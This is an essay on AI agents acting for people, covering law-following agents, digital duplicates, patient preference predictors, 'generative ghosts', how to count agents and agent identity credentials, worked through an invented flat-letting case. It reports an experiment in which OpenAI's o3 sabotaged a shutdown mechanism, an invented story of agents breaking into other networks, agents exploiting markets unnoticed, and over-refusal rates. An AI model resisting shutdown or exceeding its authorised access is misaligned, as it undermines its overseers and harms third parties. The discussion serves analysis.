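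### Uncertain law, lost loyalty and bad law

Critics of such proposals have long argued that laws are too vague for a machine to follow. O'Keefe and colleagues reply that older schemes relied on programmers to translate statutes into code, whereas language models can read the statutes themselves, look up cases and consult a lawyer if needed. In LegalBench, a 2023 test, GPT-4 applied legal rules correctly 82% of the time, and models have improved greatly since. Where lawyers disagree, an agent could act on its prediction of what a court would decide, much as US federal judges predict how a state's highest court would rule. In making that prediction, it would have to ignore any chance of bribing the judge or hiding evidence. This works less well for rules that courts rarely consider, which include many of the rules that bind governments.

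Clear law may also be inadequate. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) warns that acts that are harmless when people do them may cause harm when AI agents do them faster and at larger scale. For instance, large numbers of agents might learn to get round rules against market manipulation written with human traders in mind.

A second drawback is that users lose an agent that would do anything for them. O'Keefe and colleagues concede that every legal limit makes the principal's goals harder to achieve, and that many people might not mind an agent that broke the law in small ways. They expect a market for henchmen, agents that would break the law for their principals, which is one reason they want legal requirements. They also point out that human agents never had a duty to obey unlawful orders, so Mara would lose nothing that a human letting agent would have owed her.

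This is convincing where the order is plainly illegal, but it does not address mistaken refusals. O'Keefe and colleagues cite OpenAI's tests of GPT-4.5, a 2025 model, which complied with only 71% to 85% of acceptable requests. They also note that a human agent may take a small legal risk if the client is willing to, and are open to giving AI agents some room to do the same.

The remaining objection is that a law-following agent would enforce bad laws along with good ones. A commenter on *Law-Following AI 1*, an earlier post by O'Keefe, argued that an AI that followed human preferences would obey any obviously good law anyway. But an agent that followed only its principal's wishes would break whatever laws the principal wanted broken. Something besides those wishes has to limit it, and the main alternative to law is values the developer chooses. O'Keefe and colleagues argue that in a republic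 the law is more legitimate than those values, because elected representatives make it and independent courts can review it. They do not insist that agents obey every law, and they also allow for moral limits.

Their defence is much weaker outside a working republic. They observe that an aspiring dictator needs the help of soldiers and officials, who may refuse. Law-following agents would also refuse unlawful orders, but a dictator who already controlled the legislature and the courts could make the orders lawful. Some human officials might still refuse, but an agent limited only by the law would carry them out.

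## Whether an agent can be part of a person or a copy of one

The rules on attribution and loyalty treat Mara and her agent as separate. But someone who has relied on an agent for months may come to think of it as an extension of themselves, and an agent that has learned from years of someone's messages may write and make choices much as that person would. Either could change what the agent's acts mean for the person it acts for.

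People make three different claims about such agents:

- **The agent speaks for me.** This is a claim about authority, like Hobbes's claim about authors and actors. The agent need not resemble me at all.
- **The agent is part of me.** If so, it needs no authority, because nobody has to authorise their own memory.
- **The agent is another me.** It decides as I would, although it is separate from me.

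The false statement about pets has different implications under each view. If the agent only speaks for Mara, a court can ask whether describing the flat was part of its job. If the agent is part of her, that question doesn't arise, and she has told Tomas something false herself. If it is a copy, its words are at best evidence of what Mara would have said.

### Locke and Parfit on being the same person

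John Locke, in *An Essay Concerning Human Understanding*, called "person" a "forensic term", a word for assigning actions and the praise or blame they deserve. He thought that being conscious of having done a past act makes someone the person who did it, so if a prince's consciousness moved into a cobbler's body, the person in that body would be responsible for what the prince had done.

By this test, Mara said nothing to Tomas about pets, because she is not conscious of saying anything about them. But by the same test she did not agree to the rent either, so the test alone cannot handle cases where people act through others. Locke saw a similar difficulty with the man who cannot remember what he did when drunk. He wrote that courts punish the man anyway because they cannot tell real forgetting from pretence.

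In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Derek Parfit relied on psychological continuity rather than memory alone. Psychological continuity consists of overlapping chains of memories, intentions, beliefs and character traits. A woman of 80 may remember nothing of being six, but she remembers being 40, and at 40 she remembered being six.

Parfit then imagined one person dividing into two. Surgeons transplant each half of a man's brain into the body of a different brother, and both patients wake up with his memories and character, so each is fully continuous with him. They cannot both be him, because they are two people, and there is no reason to say that one is him rather than the other. Parfit concluded that what matters in survival is continuity rather than identity, and a person can be continuous with two successors at once.

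So even a perfect copy of Mara would not be Mara while she was still alive. The copy would be continuous with Mara as she was on the day of copying, and might even inherit some of her debts, but she would have no such continuity with what the copy did afterwards. If the copy makes a promise on Tuesday, then on Wednesday Mara has no memory of it, and she never formed the intention to keep it. On both Locke's account and Parfit's, the promise is not hers unless some rule attributes it to her.

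### The argument that an agent is part of its user

The claim that an agent is part of a person draws on *The Extended Mind*, a 1998 paper by the philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers. They imagine Inga, who remembers that a museum is on 53rd Street and walks there. Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease, looks up the address in a notebook he always carries. The notebook does for Otto what memory does for Inga, so Clark and Chalmers say that Otto believes the museum is on 53rd Street even before he looks.

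Their conditions keep this from applying to every book a person owns. Otto uses the notebook constantly, finds things in it easily and trusts it automatically. He also consciously accepted each entry when he wrote it down, though Clark and Chalmers were unsure whether to require that.

Someone could extend the reasoning to AI agents like this:

1. Whatever plays the role of a mental process for a person is part of that person's mind.
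2. A personal agent plays that role, because it remembers, compares and plans for its user.
3. So the agent is part of the user.
4. So what the agent does, the user does.

The philosophers Fred Adams and Ken Aizawa dispute the first premise, arguing that something can be closely connected to a mind without being part of it. But even if the premise is true, the argument has another problem.

The second premise fits Otto's notebook much better than Mara's agent. Only Otto writes in the notebook, whereas the agent's provider can replace the model overnight. Mara would then be relying automatically on something she had never used. Her own memory also changes without her permission, but no company can replace it.

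Her agent also forms subgoals. If she asks it to find a tenant, it may decide to attract pet owners, an aim she never accepted and does not know about. This is more like a colleague having an idea than like her recalling a belief. Even an agent that knows its user's tastes can go wrong in this way, as did the one that bought its owner a second snowboard identical to the first.

Running ten instances of an agent raises a further problem for the idea that it is part of a person's mind. If Otto kept ten notebooks, they would hold only what he had written. But ten instances of Mara's agent could each accept a different offer for the same flat. If they were all part of her mind, she would have made ten incompatible plans without noticing any of them. It seems simpler to say that ten programs are working for her.

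An agent's stored notes are a better candidate for part of its user's mind than the agent as a whole. A file that Mara has checked herself, listing her minimum rent and what is in her kitchen, comes close to meeting the conditions that Otto's notebook meets. So the extended mind may include some of the notes an agent keeps for its user, but not the model that acts on them.

Step 4 would fail even if the whole agent were part of Mara. Her heart is part of her, but she does not perform its beats, and if a doctor taps her knee and her leg hits him by reflex, she has not kicked him. Clark and Chalmers allowed that a person's beliefs might lie partly in their accountant, but nobody thinks a client embezzles whenever the accountant does. What a part of someone does is that person's act only if they intend or control it, or if a rule attributes it to them. Such a rule works just as well if the agent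 is entirely separate.

Mara might still feel that the agent is part of her. An anonymous draft paper, *The Proxy Agency Moral Shield*, argues that this feeling can weaken oversight. Its example is an investor whose trading agent has learned from three years of her transactions. The agent begins to exploit thinly traded securities at the expense of less informed traders. She can see the trades but overrides none of them, because they look like her own competent strategy. People tend to check an action when it clashes with what they wanted, so they have less reason to check an agent that closely matches them. The paper offers no data, but its theory can be tested. It predicts that harmful behaviour by a well-personalised agent should continue for some time before users start to override it.

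### Digital duplicates

A digital duplicate is an AI system that speaks and decides as a particular person would. Developers can make one by fine-tuning a model (training it further on the person's writing) or by putting information about the person into the prompt. A professor's duplicate could tutor students at night, and a dying author's could finish a book.

The philosophers John Danaher and Sven Nyholm have proposed five conditions that together make a duplicate permissible:

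- The person gives informed consent to its creation and continuing use, and can withdraw it.
- The duplicate does at least some good.
- People who deal with it know that it is a duplicate.
- Someone takes appropriate steps to limit the harm it could do.
- The situation does not call for the real person to be present.

They do not claim that every permissible duplicate must meet all five conditions, or that a permissible duplicate is always a good idea. They expect the fourth condition to be the hardest to meet, because digital files are easy to copy and hard to recall. In *Ethics of ‘digital duplicates’ or AI simulations of real people*, Hurshman, Voinea and colleagues (2026) also judge duplicates by their context, and would weigh each concern differently in, say, medicine and entertainment.

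The third condition excludes some tempting uses. In *Generative Ghosts*, Morris and Brubaker (2024) imagine a busy professional whose "generative clone" answers minor emails so well that people think she wrote the replies herself. That clone would fail the condition, and Mara's agent would fail it for the same reason if it wrote to Tomas in her style and under her name.

Current digital copies of people are also far from exact. In *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) created a "twin" of each participant by giving a language model the person's answers to more than 500 questions on personality, reasoning, economic choices and other subjects. The participants and their twins then took part in 19 new studies with 164 outcomes, such as whether they would share a particular article. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match, the twins scored 0.748. Random answers scored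 0.629, and the same model with no personal information scored 0.734. A version given only 14 demographic facts about each person scored 0.746, which was not significantly worse than the full twin.

The researchers also measured whether people who gave higher or lower answers than others had twins that did the same. The average correlation was about 0.20, compared with 0.145 for twins given only demographic facts. So the extra answers carried some information about the individual, but not much.

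An earlier experiment by Park and colleagues had far more promising results. Their twins, built from two-hour interviews, predicted people's answers about 85% as accurately as people repeated their own answers later. The difference may be partly due to how the studies measured accuracy. Park and colleagues calculated correlations across many questions for each person, and a model can do well on that by knowing how people in general answer. Peng and colleagues compared different people's answers to the same question, which is a better test of whether a twin captures a particular person. However, Peng and colleagues tested only one way of building twins, and newer models may do better.

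### Predicting what a patient would choose

A copy of a person might be most useful when that person can no longer answer. *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare* (Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2024) begins with the case of S, a 26-year-old woman in a persistent vegetative state. She left no instructions, and her husband and parents disagree about whether she would want tube feeding to continue. Under the usual standard, substituted judgment, relatives should choose as the patient would have chosen. Earp and colleagues cite studies in which relatives matched the patient's choice only slightly more often than chance when no treatment was clearly best.

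An older proposal would predict S's wishes from a survey of people of similar age and background. Critics objected that this treats her as a member of a group and ignores her own values. Earp and colleagues therefore propose a personalised patient preference predictor, or P4, a language model fine-tuned on S's emails, medical records, questionnaire answers or other material. Relatives and doctors could ask it about her likely wishes.

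Some critics object that a machine cannot appreciate a patient's reasons. Earp and colleagues answer that people do not demand this of relatives. If a husband remembers what his wife said she wanted but never understood why, his report still counts. Another objection is that patients may care how others work out their wishes. S, for example, might hate the thought of a model reading her old posts. Earp and colleagues would let people refuse a P4 in advance or limit its sources. This answers the objection for people who plan ahead, but P4s are meant largely for patients who have not done so.

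Marchegiani (2026) argues in *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary* that if S's messages show what she wanted, her family can read them, and if they do not, the model fills the gap with patterns from other people's writing, in a voice that sounds like hers. Fine-tuning also discards context, so a joke may count as much as a considered statement. Marchegiani would instead use AI to find S's relevant statements and show them word for word, with their dates and sources.

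A P4 might still have an advantage when the evidence is hundreds of small choices that each mean little alone. But Peng and colleagues' twins did poorly at combining many small clues about a person, so for now the search tool seems the safer choice.

In one encouraging test, *Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction* (2025) used survey data from 1,811 people in Switzerland to predict whether they would want resuscitation if their heart and breathing stopped. Its models were correct up to 70.6% of the time, more often than the participants' partners. The model that used only demographic data also beat the partners, so the result is weak evidence that personalisation improves prediction. The study did not test a language model fine-tuned on anyone's writing.

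Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2026), in *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction*, acknowledge that they have not yet completed and formally tested a P4 of their own. They suggest comparing its predictions with healthy people's answers about imagined illnesses. This is probably the best test available, but *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* cites a review in which about 30% of patients changed their end-of-life preferences unpredictably, so a model that captured S perfectly at 25 could still be wrong about what she would want now.

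### Generative ghosts

Morris and Brubaker use the term "generative ghost" for a duplicate of someone who has died. Unlike a memorial page, it can say new things and perhaps act. They suggest that a dead author's ghost might earn money for the family by writing new books, or that a ghost might help settle a dispute over a will.

A person's death affects the claims that an agent can act for them, be part of them or be a copy of them. Under the Restatement, a principal's death ends an agent's actual authority once the agent has notice of it, so a ghost (an agent modelled on someone who has died) that sells books would have to act for the heirs. The ghost also cannot be part of a mind that no longer exists. But the claim that it is a copy of the person becomes a little stronger, because the original is no longer alive alongside it. On Parfit's account, a single perfect ghost might preserve much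 of what matters in survival. Real ghosts are far from perfect, though, and a family could make several, each for a different audience.

Bereaved people may care more about whether a ghost's replies feel right than whether they are true. *Designing Conversations with the Dead* (Manning, Sullivan and colleagues, 2026) reports this for two kinds of ghost. Its 16 participants each chatted with both kinds, which were based on someone they had lost. GPT-4 wrote the replies, which a researcher checked and passed on. One ghost spoke as the dead person, and the other described the person from outside. Participants preferred the first for its immediacy but feared relying on it too much. Several still talked to the second as if it were the person. The study was small and each conversation lasted about 20 minutes, so it shows little about long-term effects on grief.

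This tolerance is harmless when a ghost misremembers a holiday, but not when the family asks it what the will meant. A dead person cannot correct their ghost the way a living person can correct a duplicate. Morris and Brubaker also warn of a "second death", when a ghost disappears and the family grieves again. *Afterlife Delegation Protocol* (2026) notes that existing ghosts last only as long as a company hosts them, and it explores a design for one that nobody could switch off. That would prevent a second death, but the family could not stop the ghost if it misrepresented their relative.

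In *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood*, Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025) imagine a family that consults an AI ghost of its late matriarch for decades and comes to treat it as an ancestor. They see personhood as a bundle of rights and responsibilities that a community grants for practical reasons. Like Locke, they link the word "person" to its social use, but they do not require consciousness. On their view, the family could owe the ghost care without believing that its advice came from her.

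### Acts that lose their point

Danaher and Nyholm's fifth condition rules out using a duplicate where the real person should be present. Their example is someone who sends a duplicate to chat with their spouse each evening. The spouse wants that person's attention, which even a better duplicate would not provide. The same test gives different results for promises, apologies, consent and votes.

A person can delegate a promise to an agent if its main purpose is to settle who owes what. Mara's agent can commit her to handing over the keys on 1 June, because she chose to be bound by deals of that kind and can find out what she owes. It can't promise for her to stand by a friend, because the friend wants Mara herself to have decided, and an accurate prediction by a copy of her that she would do so is no substitute. Even in places that allow a soldier to marry by proxy, the soldier has already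 chosen whom to marry.

**An apology** depends more on the person. If Mara learns that the statement about pets was false and regrets it, her agent can help with the wording and arrange a refund. If the agent apologises before she knows about the error, nobody has admitted a fault or regretted it. Tomas may be glad of the money, but he would have reason to feel cheated if he thought the apology came from her.

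**Consent** gives a person control over what others may do to them. Mara can consent in advance to any tenant who meets her conditions, and her agent can apply them. But a model's prediction that she would agree to surgery is not consent, however accurate, because she may want to refuse precisely when everyone expects her to say yes. A P4 could therefore advise but not consent for S, and someone with legal authority would still have to decide.

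Britain lets some voters appoint a proxy to cast their vote, but the voter still chooses how to vote. If a duplicate worked out the choice by itself, the election would estimate voters' choices, as an opinion poll does, instead of recording them. Peng and colleagues' evidence suggests the estimates would also be poor for individuals, since a duplicate might vote largely as people of the same age, income and party usually do.

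These answers partly depend on custom. Danaher and Nyholm point out that paying strangers to mourn at a parent's funeral would seem disrespectful in many places, but it showed respect in ancient Rome and still does in Taiwan. People might likewise come to accept an apology from a duplicate. Custom seems less able to change the answer about consent. The purpose of consent is to leave the decision with the person, and replacing it with a prediction takes that decision away, whatever people think of the practice.

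### What "not like me" can mean

All these judgements depend on some idea of what a duplicate has to match. *AI-Mediated Self* (2026), a review of 102 papers on human-computer interaction, found six overlapping ideas of the self. In the most common, found in 59 papers, the self is a set of psychological needs and abilities. In others, it is something formed by relationships and culture, what people show to others, a continuing process of change, or a set of values. In the least common, found in 30 papers, it is a life story. In 24 of the papers, AI spoke or acted as the person's representative.

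The review gives the example of a job applicant who reads an essay written with AI help and feels that it "does not sound like me". The essay may make the applicant sound more confident than they wanted. It may join their past jobs into a career story they do not recognise, or praise prestigious achievements and leave out what they care about. A developer who fixed the tone would solve only the first of these problems.

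Mara could have the same trouble with a duplicate. It might match the self she shows to others by haggling politely in her usual phrases, but fail to match her values by turning down a student she would have wanted to help. Two friends could disagree about whether the duplicate was like her if one judged by its messages and the other by its choice of tenant, and both could be right.

Their disagreement would not affect the lease. The six ideas concern how people understand and express themselves, whereas Locke's "person" is a term for deciding who answers for an act. Whether an agent can bind Mara to a rent of 1,600 euros may depend on whether she authorised it, rather than on how closely it resembles her.

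## Which agent acted, and for whom

Whether Mara authorised the statement about pets matters only once somebody has connected it with her. Tomas has only a message, and the subagent that wrote it may have stopped running seconds later. He needs to know whose agent it was before he can complain. Preventing the same agent from misleading the next tenant would also require knowing which agent it was, which is harder to establish.

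*How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) gives these problems separate names. **Thin identity** is the link from an AI system's action to the human or organisation behind it. Know Your Customer rules similarly require banks to find out who is behind an account. **Thick identity** is the boundary between one AI agent, with its own stable goals, and another. A court can question Mara if it has thin identity, and with thick identity it could also act against the agent itself, for example by cancelling its licence or taking money it controls.

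### Counting the agents in a home network

Arbel and colleagues begin with an invented story set in 2030. An AI app offers to speed up a slow home internet connection, and the householder taps "Yes". The app's agent, a version of Claude, starts 17 copies of itself. Some measure the connection, while others consult an analysis service that runs on a GPT model. A group of small, cheap Qwen agents examine the router and look for other networks nearby. Alexa, which manages the household's devices, coordinates with them all. Twenty minutes later, Alexa reports that the connection could be 60% better.

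Three months later, two FBI agents knock on the door. The home network has been using default passwords to get into other people's networks, including a defence contractor's, and use them. The householder asks Claude to investigate. Claude finds that the Qwen agents consulted MeshBoost, a crowd-sourced mapping service with its own AIs, and that something identifying itself as "Claude 6.1-Agent (build 3847.20b)" approved one of the routes. The Qwen agents no longer exist, MeshBoost says its AIs only pass on users' data, and nobody admits to running the agent that called itself Claude.

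The number of agents in this story depends on what one counts:

| What counts as one agent | Total | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A model | Three to five | Claude, GPT and Qwen, plus whatever runs Alexa and MeshBoost |
| A running instance | More than 20 | 18 instances of Claude and an unstated number of the others |
| A task | About five | Measuring, analysing, searching for networks, managing the house, mapping |
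| A set of shared goals | One or more | One if they all served the householder, more if some served MeshBoost or a stranger |

For thick identity, Arbel and colleagues favour counting agents by their goals. They also describe a version of the story in which a criminal tells a GPT agent to build a network of hijacked machines. The GPT agent starts 15 Qwen agents, which set a trap for an innocent Claude agent. The GPT and Qwen agents share a goal that Claude does not, but counting by model or by instance would treat them as separate from one another.

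Counting agents by their goals is difficult because nobody can observe goals directly. Two instances may behave alike while pursuing different goals, or differently while pursuing the same one. An agent can also change piece by piece, with a new model one month and new instructions the next, until nothing of the original remains.

Forecasters have the same difficulty. *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* (2026) notes that any count of individuals must deal with systems that people can clone, fork or move between machines. Counting basic computations instead avoids having to tell individuals apart, though it's unclear what the total means. That may be enough for a forecast, but a court needs an identifiable party to fine.

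### Anna, Betty and the point of a penalty

Arbel and colleagues explain why the boundary matters by imagining identical twins, Anna and Betty. Whenever either twin does something wrong, Anna gets the blame. If Betty does not care what happens to Anna, no punishment will deter her.

In another version, both twins are happy as long as either one gets what she wants. Anna will then confess to whatever Betty did, or give Betty her savings before a court can take them. Here the law would have to treat the twins as a single agent, rather than as two agents as in the original case, and punish both for what either did.

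A penalty deters only if it falls on something the wrongdoer cares about. For an AI agent, "cares about" only has to mean that the agent changes its behaviour to protect that thing. Arbel and colleagues do not claim that AI agents are conscious. Shutting down one instance would be a weak penalty for a system if its other instances carried on towards the same goal. The penalty would be stronger if the goal was for this particular instance to do the job, just as someone who wants to climb Kilimanjaro is not satisfied when a friend climbs it.

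There is some evidence on which of these describes current models. Arbel and colleagues cite 2025 experiments by Palisade Research, a safety organisation, in which OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in 79 of 100 initial runs. It resisted less when the prompt referred to shutting down "the machine" instead of "yourself". Models that already resisted did so more when told that they were the only copy and would never run again. Arbel and colleagues take this as a sign that some models extend their self-concern to copies. They may be right, but the warning was also more dramatic, and a model trained on human writing might react to the drama without tracking which copies survive.

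Companies already have to guess what an agent's goals depend on. Anthropic has committed to preserving the weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) of the models it retires, partly to make models less likely to resist shutdown. This can work only if keeping the weights serves the agent's goals, which it wouldn't if those goals depended on one conversation or one store of memories.

### Is the human behind the agent enough?

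Many lawyers would say that none of this matters. Jack Balkin argued in 2015 that the law does not treat AI agents as bearers of rights or responsibilities, so the key legal question is how to divide rights and duties among human beings. Ryan Calo wrote that year that there was little to gain from pretending that robots had anything like intent. On this view, thin identity is all the law needs, because the people behind an agent have money and reputations, and a court can question them.

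Arbel and colleagues quote both and reply with an example. If a Walmart employee went on a murderous rampage, the law might hold the company liable for ordering it or for careless supervision. But it would be perverse if the law could punish only Walmart and never the employee, who knew of the plan and could have prevented the murders by not committing them. They argue that AI agents put their principals in Walmart's position. A principal does not know exactly what goals training has produced and cannot predict each decision. Checking every step would use up the time the agent was supposed to save. Someone who asks an agent to organise a poetry reading has never thought about most of the choices it will make, such as what to do when two readers' schedules clash.

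The point about supervision is convincing. Matt Robb's agent, for example, gave his address to a stranger without his knowledge. But the point shows only that penalties on principals leave a gap, not that penalties on agents would fill it. Prison can deter an employee because the employee can think about it beforehand. For a penalty to deter an AI agent, the agent would need to have information about it, adjust its behaviour in response, and last long enough to have something to lose. Arbel and colleagues have built an online simulation in which language models adapt their choices as legal penalties change, which is some evidence that agents could meet the first two conditions. To meet the third, they propose letting AIs run a new kind of company that has human owners and its own assets.

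Balkin and Calo's position therefore looks strongest for short-lived agents. Mara's subagent may exist for less than a minute and owns nothing, so only a human or a company can be held responsible. It would make more sense to penalize the agent itself if it ran for years and managed its own funds.

### Instance, persona or model

Philosophers have also asked where one AI ends and another begins, because they want to know whose welfare might matter, if any AI's does. *Functional Selves and AI Welfare* (Yoshizawa and Kanai, November 2026) starts from recent work that proposes the instance, the persona or the model as the individual whose welfare is in question.

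**The model** is the simplest candidate. Beckmann and Butlin (2026), in *Where is the Mind?*, summarise the usual objections. A model is an abstract object that does not change during a conversation, and it behaves so differently in different contexts that no single set of beliefs and desires fits it. In the flat example, Mara's and Tomas's agents run on the same model, so this view oddly implies that a single agent bargained with itself and gave itself false information about pets.

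Identifying the agent by its hardware instead does not help. A data centre in New York may process one message of a conversation and a data centre in Texas the next, while a single chip works on many people's conversations at once.

**The instance** fits everyday experience better, because it is the model as it runs in one conversation, wherever the computing happens. In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, Chalmers defends the similar view that people talk to a virtual entity that belongs to a conversation's thread of memory. If a service switches models halfway through a conversation, a new instance takes over, but on Chalmers's view the same entity continues. The thread seems more useful to Tomas, because a promise made at three o'clock should still hold if the provider changes the model at four.

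The philosopher Jonathan Birch doubts that any individual persists through a conversation. A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, running the network again for each one. Birch argues that only the transcript and the similarity of the weights connect one step to the next, and that this is not enough to make a continuing individual.

Beckmann and Butlin reply that much more carries over. The model stores internal results for every earlier token and uses them to produce each new one. In Llama 3 70B, a small model by current standards, the prediction at the 101st token uses 64,000 connections to these stored results, one for each combination of 8 attention heads, 80 layers and 100 earlier positions. This answers Birch well, but only within a single conversation. A subagent normally starts with only a written prompt, so by this measure Mara's agent and its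 three subagents are four individuals.

**The persona** is a recognisable character with stable values, such as the helpful assistant that companies train their models to be. Beckmann and Butlin draw on a 2026 study by Lu and colleagues, who had three open models play 275 roles, from analyst to ghost, and recorded the models' internal activity. The roles differed along fairly few dimensions, and in one model, Gemma 2 27B, four accounted for 70% of the variation. The most important ran from roles close to the usual assistant, such as teacher and librarian, to fantastical ones such as demons.

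A long conversation can move a model along this dimension until it takes on a character that says it is conscious, which Chalmers calls "Aura". Beckmann and Butlin took a conversation in which the open model Qwen 3 32B had become Aura. Without changing the text, they shifted only the stored internal results for the model's own earlier words, by about 15% towards the assistant. They then asked each version "who are you?" ten times. The unedited model always called itself a "ghost in the machine", and the edited one always called itself a "language model". The persona therefore depended partly on the stored results and not just on the words in the conversation. This was a small experiment on one model, and they describe the results as preliminary.

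Beckmann and Butlin describe two ways to count minds by persona. On the *instance-persona view*, each stretch of a conversation in one persona is a separate mind, so a conversation that drifts from assistant to Aura contains two minds, one after the other. On the *model-persona view*, all of a model's conversations in the same persona belong to one mind, present on many servers at once. They consider both views serious candidates but do not choose between them.

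Both views awkwardly imply that a change of persona creates a different mind, so an agent could escape responsibility for its misdeeds by changing character. Yet people still regard Phineas Gage, a railway worker, as one man, although his character was very different after an iron rod passed through his brain. Similarly, Aura can still access everything the assistant did earlier in the conversation. The model-persona view has the further problem that one mind can have branches that share no memories and may believe opposite things. On that view, if both agents kept to the usual assistant persona, the same mind would also be on both sides of the deal over Mara's flat.

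Yoshizawa and Kanai propose a different unit, the "functional self". It consists of the memories a system treats as its own, its picture of itself, its beliefs, and its goals, all of which must guide what it does. Two systems are the same self to the degree that these contents and their roles are similar. Two copies of an agent therefore start as the same self and diverge as their experiences differ. An agent that moves to a new model stays the same self if its memories and goals still guide its decisions. A new agent with the old one's persona but none of its memories merely has a similar character.

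This suits a personal agent that keeps notes for months better than a view limited to one conversation does. Yoshizawa and Kanai have not yet tested it, but they suggest editing an agent's memory so that a promise it made appears to be someone else's, then seeing whether its later choices change.

However, the account has a serious drawback for assigning responsibility, because it deliberately leaves out how an agent came by its memories. Suppose a developer wrote "I told Tomas that pets are allowed" into the memory of an agent that had never contacted him. If everything else matched, that agent would count as the same self as the one that did contact him. This may be acceptable in a theory of welfare, but anyone investigating the false statement needs to know which agent sent it.

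There may be no single right unit for counting agents. Beckmann and Butlin mention a proposal by Jones and colleagues (2026) that people can count language models at different levels in different contexts. This seems the most practical approach. An investigator tracing a message needs to find the instance that sent it, while a developer correcting a fault from training must change the model. A penalty would have to affect whichever group of instances shares a goal. The instance is the easiest of these to label.

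### How a credential connects an agent to its principal

*IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) was an early proposal for labelling instances. It compares an AI system's ID to an aircraft's tail number, which can be used to find that particular aircraft's maintenance record. Each ID would contain a unique identifier and any other useful information, such as the company running the system, its safety certificates and any past incidents. The paper defines an instance as roughly one chat session, though asking for a new version of an answer would also create another instance.

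An ID could also record which instance created which. If a user told an agent to run a campaign of political manipulation, and it started a separate instance for each target, investigators could trace any of those instances back to the original. Chan and colleagues recommended only limited experiments with IDs. They thought websites should still serve agents without IDs, although payment services might restrict how fast those agents could act.

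Since then, much of the practical work has gone into adapting the systems that people use to log in. Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung (2026), in *AI Identity*, reviewed about 80 sources on these efforts, up to April 2026. Mara's agent could use the methods they describe as follows:

1. **The credential names the principal.** Mara logs in and approves the agent. The login service then issues a token, a digitally signed record that lists Mara and the agent in separate fields. If the agent simply used Mara's password, a letting site could not tell the two apart.
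2. **It limits the agent's authority.** The token might allow the agent to answer enquiries and accept offers of at least 1,500 euros until 1 June. For anything else, the login service can send a request to Mara's phone, and the agent has to wait for her approval.
3. **Subagents receive a narrower version.** Each time an agent passes on its authority, the permissions may shrink but never grow. A subagent that answers questions about the flat would be unable to accept an offer.
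4. **The other side checks it.** The letting site verifies the signature, and also that the sender holds a secret key matching the token. A thief who copied the token without the key could not use it.
5. **Mara can revoke it.** If she changes her mind, the login service immediately alerts the sites that accept the token, so they don't go on trusting it until it expires.

Much of this already exists. The widely used OAuth standard works well when one person authorises one program. The third step is the weak one, because by April 2026 no standard ready for general use let every service along a chain of agents trace and verify the authority back to the original human. The security section of a leading draft standard still contained the placeholder "TODO Security". Services also have no common vocabulary for permissions, so software often cannot determine whether one permission is narrower than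 another.

This may not matter much for Mara, since one provider probably runs her agent and its subagents and has records of them all. It would matter a great deal in the home-network story, where the chain runs through several companies. *AI Agents & Agency in the Internet Ecosystem* (Tang and Saadé, 2026) proposes records that let investigators reconstruct both what each agent did and how authority passed through such a system. It also proposes that permission depend on an agent's behaviour over time, so that a service could withdraw it if the agent started acting strangely.

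### Shared keys, new names and lost privacy

Many organisations do not take even the first step. In a 2026 Gravitee survey cited by Otsuka and colleagues, 45.6% ran their agents on shared keys, and only 21.9% gave agents their own identities. If ten agents use one key, the records identify the organisation but not the agent that acted. That can be enough to establish whom to sue, but not what went wrong or which agent to stop.

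Anyone who copies an agent can also copy its credential, unless the credential works on only one machine. Hundreds of copies could then present the same credential and, for example, each vote in a system that rates sellers. Tying a credential to protected hardware makes copying harder, but Otsuka and colleagues note that an attacker can replicate the protected environment on other machines.

One agent can just as easily have many names. Some schemes use decentralised identifiers, which people create from a cryptographic key without a registrar. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (Ramil, Al Kafi and colleagues, 2026) assumes that attackers can register valid identifiers and copy models at negligible cost. A dishonest letting agent with bad reviews could return the same afternoon under a new name with no reviews. This weakens one of the main reasons to treat strangers fairly, which is to protect one's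 reputation.

Ramil and colleagues propose tying each name to a responsible human through a grant of authority that expires. They would add a fingerprint of the model and a record of how the agent normally behaves, so that a sudden change could reveal that somebody had secretly swapped the model.

*Binding Agent ID* (Lin, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to verify who is operating an agent and whether its code is still the code its owner registered. A secret key can't establish either, because it proves only that someone has the key. In this design, the owner unlocks the agent with a biometric such as a fingerprint. The agent then supplies a mathematical proof that it is running the registered program, and the other side can check the proof in milliseconds.

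Both designs make a new name less useful, because the old and new names lead to the same person. They deal with disposable names by strengthening thin identity, and leave open whether the agent behind both names is "the same". They also depend on that person being the real operator, but a fraudster could pay other people to register the fraudster's agents.

Even a perfect credential would not show that an agent was doing what its principal wanted. Otsuka and colleagues point out that an agent's credentials remain valid when a hostile message takes control of it. Similarly, a subagent with permission to describe Mara's flat passes every check when it describes the flat wrongly.

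Good credentials also put at risk the privacy of people who have done nothing wrong. If every act of an agent can be traced to its principal, a company with access to the records could see each flat Tomas asked about, what he could afford, and perhaps that he was planning to leave his partner. Chan and colleagues suggested showing different people different parts of an ID. Mara might learn only that a verified person was behind Tomas's agent, while the authorities could obtain his name if they needed it.

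Cryptographic methods called zero-knowledge proofs can support this by showing that a statement is true without revealing the data behind it. But they do not hide when a check took place or who asked for it, and a long record of checks can reveal a lot about someone. Otsuka and colleagues found no system that both lets investigators connect events and protects privacy by keeping those events separate.

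Strict rules can also backfire. Otsuka and colleagues warn that if an organisation blocks every agent without official credentials, employees will move their agents to unmonitored channels. It seems better to require strong credentials only when the stakes are high. Chan and colleagues thought IDs were most clearly justified when an agent makes payments or contacts real people. By that standard, Tomas's agent could browse listings anonymously but would need a credential before making an offer.

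### Tracing the false statement to Mara

Suppose Tomas arrives with his dog, and the building's manager turns him away. His agent has kept the message about pets and the token that came with it. The token lists Mara as the principal, her letting agent as the agent acting for her, and the subagent as the sender. The letting site confirms that the signature is genuine and that the subagent had permission that day to answer questions about the flat. Because there is a dispute, the site also gives Mara's full name and address to Tomas. He has traced the statement to her, even though the subagent that wrote it no longer exists.

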